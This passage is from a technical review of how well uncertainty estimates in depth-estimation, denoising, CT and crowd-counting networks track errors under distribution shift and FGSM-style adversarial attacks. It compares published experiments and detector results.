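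When the training and test data came from the same distribution, the intervals contained close to 90% of the true values. No method stayed calibrated on every dataset once the distribution shifted. In a cell-counting task, where training images contained 50 to 150 cells and test images contained 1 to 200, the coverage of an ensemble with variance outputs fell to about 59%. On microscope images of tissue from other hospitals, most methods covered between 55% and 70%. As Gustafsson and colleagues increased the shift in steps, coverage fell progressively.

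They then let the system abstain by fitting a density to the features of the training images and rejecting any test image whose density was lower than that of 95% of validation images. The table shows the effect on a single network with a variance output. The last column is a rough calculation from the rounded published figures.

| Task | Coverage, all images | Images accepted | Coverage, accepted images | Coverage, rejected images |
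|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting cells | 54% | 54% | 89% | about 13% |
| Heart chamber volume | 73% | 71% | 75% | about 68% |

In the cell task, the system rejected the images with bad intervals, which fixed the calibration. In the heart task, it rejected 29% of the images, but its intervals were nearly as good on those as on the ones it kept. Most of the failures were on images it had accepted as familiar.

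The cell images are synthetic, and across the benchmark, rejecting images by density worked almost perfectly on synthetic datasets but helped only slightly on real ones. Gustafsson and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that real images may need better density models. Rejecting images by predicted variance did worse than rejecting by density on both kinds of dataset.

Radar images provide a pixel-level test. Baumann and colleagues trained a MIMO network to estimate vegetation from satellite radar, using labels only for water, wetland and ice. Its epistemic variance on the omitted land types was much higher than that of a network trained on all types, while the aleatoric variance differed less. The epistemic variance also rose over Dubai, in squares where radio interference had corrupted the radar image and the errors were large. These results fit the argument about disagreement,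 and the variance also showed where in the image the problem was.

The network trained on every type of land had water in its training data, but water was still hard to predict because radar does not penetrate the surface, while the optical measurements the network has to match partly do. The error over water was 2.3 times that over land. The aleatoric variance was 2.9 times as high but the epistemic variance only 1.4 times, so a system that flagged pixels by epistemic variance alone would have missed most of the problem.

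### Depth foundation models

It is hard to say which images are unfamiliar to a model trained on millions of varied images, so researchers have mostly tested whether its uncertainty still matches its errors on a new dataset. In Landgraf and colleagues' experiments with Depth Anything V2, the clearest shift was from HOPE's synthetic training images to its real test images. On those test images, the small model's variance output caught only slightly more errors than random flags would. Missing depth labels may distort this result, but it gives no reason to expect a better encoder to preserve the ranking of errors under a shift.

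Sudhakar and colleagues applied their comparison of camera views to an unmodified Depth Anything V2 on 100 indoor videos from the ScanNet dataset. Using only the predicted depths, the method produced well-calibrated uncertainties in many cases. It doesn't require an ensemble or a definition of what is unfamiliar. But calibration on these videos doesn't show whether the method would assign higher uncertainty to an unfamiliar scene than to an ordinary one.

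Larger models may also weaken the disagreement signal. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) bases this concern on the fact that averages vary less than individual predictions. If single networks' predictions for the harp have a variance of 0.41 square metres, averages over groups of ten independent networks have a variance of only 0.041 square metres. The paper demonstrates the effect with random forests, which disagree less as each forest gets more trees, and suggests that a large neural network may act internally like an average of many networks. Several large depth networks could then agree closely about a harp even if none of them had learned anything about harps.

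The only comparison of this kind in Hornauer's depth experiments suggests the opposite, because MC dropout detected outdoor photographs far better with Pixelformer than with the smaller Monodepth2. However, the two networks also differ in design and image resolution, and MC dropout applies different masks to one network rather than using separately trained networks.

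## Whether uncertainty reveals adversarial inputs

An adversarial image contains no unfamiliar object or scene that could make plausible networks disagree. Several groups have tested whether uncertainty rises anyway, mostly with a simple attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

### One small step that increases the loss

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced FGSM for image classifiers. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, but this attack uses the gradient with respect to the image. For each pixel value, the gradient's sign shows whether brightening or darkening would increase the loss. FGSM moves every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

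$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big),$$

where f(x) is the network's depth map and y is the measured one.

FGSM changes each input value only slightly, but the effects add up. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. The depth networks in the experiments below take images of 160 × 128 pixels with three colour channels, or 61,440 values. If all the gradients had the same size, FGSM would change the loss by √61,440, or about 248, times as much as typical random noise of the same strength.

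Other versions of the attack take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each, or move toward a chosen false output instead of away from the true one. An attacker can also target one region of a dense output, such as a single vehicle, by summing the loss over only that region's pixels. The altered input pixels and the damaged pixels in the depth map can be in different places, because the encoder combines information from distant parts of the image. A detector might therefore look for altered input pixels or for damaged output pixels, and the experiments differ in which of these they test.

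### Whether an adversarial image is an unfamiliar one

Amini and colleagues call adversarial images the extreme case of OOD detection. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, support this view with an argument they attribute to Smith and Gal. Natural images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel combinations. A small artificial change will probably push an image off that surface, where the training data barely constrained the network's output. If the network's uncertainty is high everywhere off the surface, it will reveal the attack.

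Malinin and Gales acknowledge an exception to the argument. Some altered images stay on the surface because they are also plausible natural images. The network is wrong about them, but uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs cannot reveal them.

Adversarial inputs may not satisfy the condition about high uncertainty. In the two-cue model from the discussion of OOD inputs, both cues equal 1 in every training example, so the data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. If the attacked network has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and its prediction is already slightly too high, FGSM with ε = 0.1 raises both cues to 1.1 and the prediction from 1 to 1.1. The exact posterior's model variance rises only from 0.01 to 0.012. If the weights are instead 1.2 and −0.2, FGSM changes the cues to 1.1 and 0.9 and the prediction to 1.14, and the model variance triples to 0.03. Neither altered input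 occurs in the training data, but only the second attack moves the input in a direction where the predictions of plausible networks diverge.

Malinin and Gales note that an attack computed on one network can also succeed against another. If an attack pushes every member of an ensemble toward the same wrong depth, their disagreement may stay low.

An altered input can also count as OOD without appearing uncertain. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), an imperceptible change can break conformal prediction's assumption that new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration examples. The prediction sets may then greatly overstate certainty or miss the true answer. An attack can also make the sets too large to be useful, which would cause many false alarms in a warning system.

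### Depth networks under attack

Three groups applied FGSM to U-Nets trained on NYU Depth V2, and they disagree about evidential regression.

| Experiment | Training labels | Starting learning rate | Evidential uncertainty as the attack grew stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | Cleaned | 0.00005 | Rose steadily |
| Nair and colleagues | With simulated sensor faults | 0.00005 | Rose least of three methods |
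| Baumann and colleagues | Cleaned | 0.0001 | No marked shift |

In the experiment by Amini's group, every method's errors grew with ε, and so did the evidential network's uncertainty. In their example image, the uncertainty also stayed concentrated where the depth errors were. They say they were not testing a defence against state-of-the-art attacks, and in their reply to reviewers they describe FGSM as a basic method.

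Nair's group compared Gaussian, Laplace and evidential networks. Entropy rose with attack strength in all three, but least in the evidential network. The Gaussian network's entropy already varied widely under weak attacks, so it would be hard to set an entropy threshold that separates clean images from attacked ones.

Baumann and colleagues give the clearest figures. As the perturbation size ε rose from 0 to 0.02 and then 0.04, the evidential network's average error rose from 0.02 to 0.07 and then 0.09, in units of inverse depth, but its uncertainty did not change markedly. If the standard deviation of a Gaussian prediction had grown in proportion to the error, its entropy would have risen by log 4.5, or about 1.5, at ε = 0.04. Entropy did rise for their MIMO network, whose error grew from 0.01 to 0.08 and then 0.11, and for an ordinary ensemble.

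The faulty labels could explain why Nair's result differs from Amini's, because the two groups used similar networks, the same learning rate and about the same number of training steps. The labels can't explain Baumann's result, but differences in training might. Baumann's group started with twice Amini's learning rate, halved it every 20 passes through the data and used another implementation of the loss. These details could matter because Meinert's experiments showed that the evidential epistemic output partly reflects how fast the network learned each part of its task. The length of training is not an obvious explanation, since Amini's 60,000 steps of 32 images come to roughly 70 to 90 passes and Baumann's group used 100.

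The strength of the evidence penalty may also matter. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) attacks evidential image classifiers with FGSM to examine how a similar penalty affects their uncertainty. It also finds that training on attacked images is sensitive to the penalty's strength and can become ineffective. Amini's group used a strength of 0.1 for depth, while Baumann's group does not report the strength it used.

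Two studies of identical networks could disagree because they measure uncertainty differently. Baumann's group examined the entropy of the epistemic part, whereas a predictive entropy also includes the aleatoric part. The evidential loss does not determine how the network divides its variance between the two. Suppose an attack doubles the total variance at a pixel from 0.125 to 0.25 square metres, while ν, the number of imaginary measurements behind the mean, rises from 1 to 3. The epistemic share falls from a half to a quarter, so the epistemic variance stays at 0.0625. A researcher who measured only the epistemic part would report no change in uncertainty, even though the total variance had doubled.

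Another possible cause is the loss that the attack increases. If FGSM increases the negative log-likelihood, it acts directly on the uncertainty outputs, which are part of that loss, whereas any change in uncertainty is a side effect if it increases only the depth error. The three papers give the attack's name and strength but not the loss it increased.

A plot of average uncertainty against ε can show a clear upward trend even when uncertainty is a poor detector of attacked images. For example, suppose clean and attacked images have Gaussian uncertainty scores with the same spread, and the average for attacked images is one standard deviation higher. The AUROC would be 76%, but a threshold that flags 5% of clean images would catch only 26% of attacked ones.

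### Interval networks

Macdonald and colleagues tested MC dropout, a variance output and interval neural networks on image denoising and CT. *Interval Neural Networks* (Oala, Heiss and colleagues, 2020) had proposed the interval method for networks that are already trained. The method replaces each weight with a range that contains the original value and passes ranges instead of single numbers through the network.

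Suppose a unit receives the value 2, its weight lies between 0.9 and 1.2, and its bias lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Its output then lies between 1.7 and 2.5. If the next weight lies between −0.5 and −0.3, the product lies between −1.25 and −0.51, because multiplying by a negative weight turns the upper bound into the lower one and vice versa. At the last layer, every pixel has a lower bound L and an upper bound U, with the original prediction between them, and the uncertainty is the width U − L.

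Training adjusts the ranges but leaves the original weights alone. For a true value y, the loss is

$$\max(y-U,0)^2+\max(L-y,0)^2+\beta\,(U-L).$$

The first two terms penalize true values outside the interval, and the last penalizes wide intervals. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to U and L are zero, so true values lie outside the interval by β on average (counting those inside as zero). By Markov's inequality, the chance that a value lies outside by kβ or more is at most 1/k. Macdonald's group used β = 0.001 for denoising, with brightness between 0 and 1, so at least 90% of true values should lie within 0.01 of their interval.

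This bound assumes that training has reached the minimum, and it applies only to the training distribution, so it gives no guarantee for attacked images. The intervals might still widen under attack, because in a layer with positive inputs, each input widens the output interval by its value times the width of its weight's range. An attack that activates more features therefore tends to widen the output interval, though one that suppresses features could narrow it.

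An interval network needs about twice the computation of a single prediction, less than MC dropout needs. But in deep networks, the intervals can grow exponentially from layer to layer. Macdonald's group therefore used ranges only in the last 8 layers for denoising and the last 12 for CT, which left out uncertainty about earlier layers.

### Attacks and unfamiliar structures in denoising and CT

Macdonald's group searched, for each of 68 greyscale test photographs, for a small change to the input that would make the denoising network leave noise in a random 50 × 50 pixel patch. The CT test used 330 slices, all from one patient, with scans that lacked a 30° range of angles. There the attack aimed to darken a 50 × 50 pixel square, and the search did not penalize the size of the change to the input.

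In both tasks, the attack altered the image that enters the network, after the conventional reconstruction step. The researchers acknowledge that this may not be realistic, since someone who interfered with a scanner would probably have to alter the raw measurements. Other researchers have carried out such attacks.

The second experiment used unfamiliar structures instead of attacks. These were the black and white pixels for denoising and the dove for CT. The table shows the average correlation between the change in each uncertainty map and either the damage from the attack or the region with the unfamiliar structure.

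| Method | Denoising, attack | Denoising, unfamiliar noise | CT, attack | CT, dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval network | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| MC dropout | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Variance output | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The interval network did best in every column except the first. Its lead over the variance output on attacked CT images is uncertain, because the variance output's score had a standard deviation of 0.12 over three runs. Its lead on unfamiliar structures is larger and more consistent.

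MC dropout had the lowest correlation in both attack columns, which conflicts with the usual expectation that model uncertainty detects strange inputs and data uncertainty doesn't. One possible reason is that the denoising network had a dropout rate of only 5%, so its masked versions shared nearly all their features and the attack may have affected them in the same way. In CT, the dropout estimate was also noisy. A variance estimated from 16 passes has a relative sampling error of about 37%, so two maps of the same slice can differ by chance. The 128 passes used for denoising reduce this error to about 13%, so sampling noise is a weaker explanation for the score of 0.20.

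The variance output's success in denoising may depend on the kind of damage. The attack made the network leave noise in a patch, and a network trained to predict its errors may have learned to associate noisy texture with larger errors. An attack that smoothly removed a small tumour from a scan would leave no such texture. The lower score on attacked CT images is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

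### A score that needs the clean image

To calculate the correlations, Macdonald's group subtracted the uncertainty map for the clean image from the one for the attacked image and took the absolute value at each pixel. A deployed system has only the image it receives, so it can't make this comparison. Taking the absolute value also means that a fall in uncertainty counts as a success. The next table gives an invented example with two methods.

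| Part of the image | Uncertainty before the attack | Method A, after | Method B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged patch | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Undamaged flat area | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Undamaged edges | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With both methods, the uncertainty changes by 0.08 in the patch and not at all elsewhere, so both get a perfect correlation if the damage is uniform. But method A gives the damaged patch the lowest uncertainty in the image, so a threshold on its uncertainty map would flag the patch last. Method B raises the patch's uncertainty, but ordinary edges still have higher uncertainty.

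Macdonald's correlations therefore show that the attack affected the uncertainty map where it did damage, but not that the map would have flagged the damage. A correlation with the attacked map alone, or the share of damaged pixels whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold set on clean images, would test this directly.

Another limitation of the dove test is that it compares the uncertainty with the altered region rather than with reconstruction errors. If the network reconstructed the inside of the dove correctly and blurred only its outline, a method that marked the whole dove would score better than one that marked only the blurred outline.

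### Finding the attacked part of a crowd

*Using Depth for Pixel-Wise Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Crowd Counting* (Liu, Salzmann and Fua, 2019) tested detectors that are given only the attacked image. Its networks predict the density of people at each pixel, and these densities are summed to estimate the size of the crowd. The attack altered one quarter of each image, usually by up to 15 brightness steps out of 255. On the largest of three datasets, a single FGSM step raised the average counting error from about 4 people to 62. In one example from the iterated attack, the estimate for a crowd of 51 fell from 51.8 to 18.1.

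They flagged pixels whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold and measured the overlap with the altered quarter as the area in both regions divided by the area in either. Flagging a random quarter of the pixels scores 0.14, and a random half scores 0.20. Flagging every pixel would score 0.25, which is a better baseline because it requires no information. The table shows the range of scores over eight versions of the attack.

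| Detector | ShanghaiTechRGBD | MICC | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output | 0.20–0.28 | 0.28–0.33 | 0.22–0.26 |
| MC dropout | 0.23–0.24 | 0.23–0.28 | 0.22–0.25 |
| Ensemble | 0.28–0.36 | 0.30–0.37 | 0.16–0.21 |
| Depth check | 0.45–0.58 | 0.40–0.49 | 0.36–0.49 |

MC dropout was never much better than flagging everything, and the variance output was only slightly better on MICC. The ensemble was somewhat informative on two datasets but did worse than the baseline on Venice. Each uncertainty method reportedly used its best threshold, but a threshold low enough to flag every pixel would have raised any score below 0.25. The search probably left out such low thresholds, so the small differences between methods mean little.

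These results look much worse than Macdonald's correlations, likely partly because the detectors had no clean image for comparison. A raw uncertainty map includes the ordinary uncertainty of a crowded scene, which can hide the effect of the attack. The detectors also had a different task: they had to find altered input pixels, and altering one quarter of an image can change the density and its uncertainty in other quarters.

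The depth check worked better because it uses outside information, which an uncertainty map doesn't have. The same encoder feeds a second decoder that predicts depth, and the system flags pixels where this depth differs too much from a reference, such as a sensor's depth map of the scene. An attack on the density tends to disturb the predicted depth too. Some of the eight versions of the attack took the depth check into account, and most of these were harder to detect. When the attacker put much more weight on keeping the depth unchanged, the overlap for one version fell from 0.45 to 0.30, but the counting error also fell, from 64 people to 15. The check limited the damage even when it no longer located the attack well.

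None of the eight versions accounted for the uncertainty maps. The uncertainty methods performed poorly against attackers who were not trying to evade them.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Image classification has a longer history of such tests. In 2017, Feinman and colleagues proposed detecting attacks by their high variance under MC dropout. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) reports that this caught 96% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with false alarms on 1% of clean ones. Smith and Gal studied the approach further in 2018. According to Malinin and Gales, an earlier comparison of detectors had found dropout uncertainty harder to evade than the others. However, attackers who account for the uncertainty measure have since defeated such detectors, as Ledda and colleagues describe.

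An attacker who ignores the detector is called unaware, and one who takes it into account is called adaptive. A test with an unaware attacker measures how often uncertainty rises as a side effect of damage to the output. A high catch rate in such a test, like Feinman's 96%, is therefore weak evidence that the detector would catch adaptive attackers. A low catch rate is more informative, because a detector that misses attackers who make no effort to evade it is unlikely to catch those who do. So the poor crowd results probably also apply to adaptive attackers, while the rising uncertainty in Amini's experiment might not.

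Malinin and Gales propose counting an attack as successful only if it both changes the output and escapes detection. If an attack changes the output for 80% of images and the detector misses a tenth of those, the joint success rate is 8%. A network can lower this rate by resisting attacks or by detecting them. Depth estimation would also need a threshold for how large an error counts as success, such as changing a vehicle's estimated distance by more than 10%. The joint rate should be reported with the false alarm rate on clean images, since a system that flags everything would have a joint rate of zero.

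Adaptive attacks don't always succeed easily. Malinin and Gales tested Prior Networks, classifiers trained to be uncertain on a supplied set of OOD images, and found it very hard to construct attacks that evaded detection, even with full knowledge of the detector. Unlike the depth networks above, these classifiers were given explicit examples of where to be uncertain. However, someone must choose suitable OOD images for the training, and the result may not carry over from predicting classes to predicting continuous depths.

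Adaptive tests remain scarce in regression. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, observe that most tests of Bayesian robustness use standard attacks on the average prediction, and attacks designed to manipulate uncertainty are rare. They suggest that regression has received less attention partly because it has no class boundaries to define a successful attack. Their regression experiments include linear models and a Bayesian neural network. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) includes an attack on predictive entropy, but its experiments cover handwritten digits and two small tabular datasets, on wine and building energy. Neither paper tests on depth maps or reconstructed scans.

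Dense networks are still vulnerable to adversarial inputs. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues projected patterns of light onto real objects and made parts of the objects disappear from the depth map. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) found that invisible changes to the input could make state-of-the-art reconstruction methods insert false structures into MRI scans. The paper leaves the detection of unreliable reconstructions to future work and suggests its attack as a benchmark for detectors.
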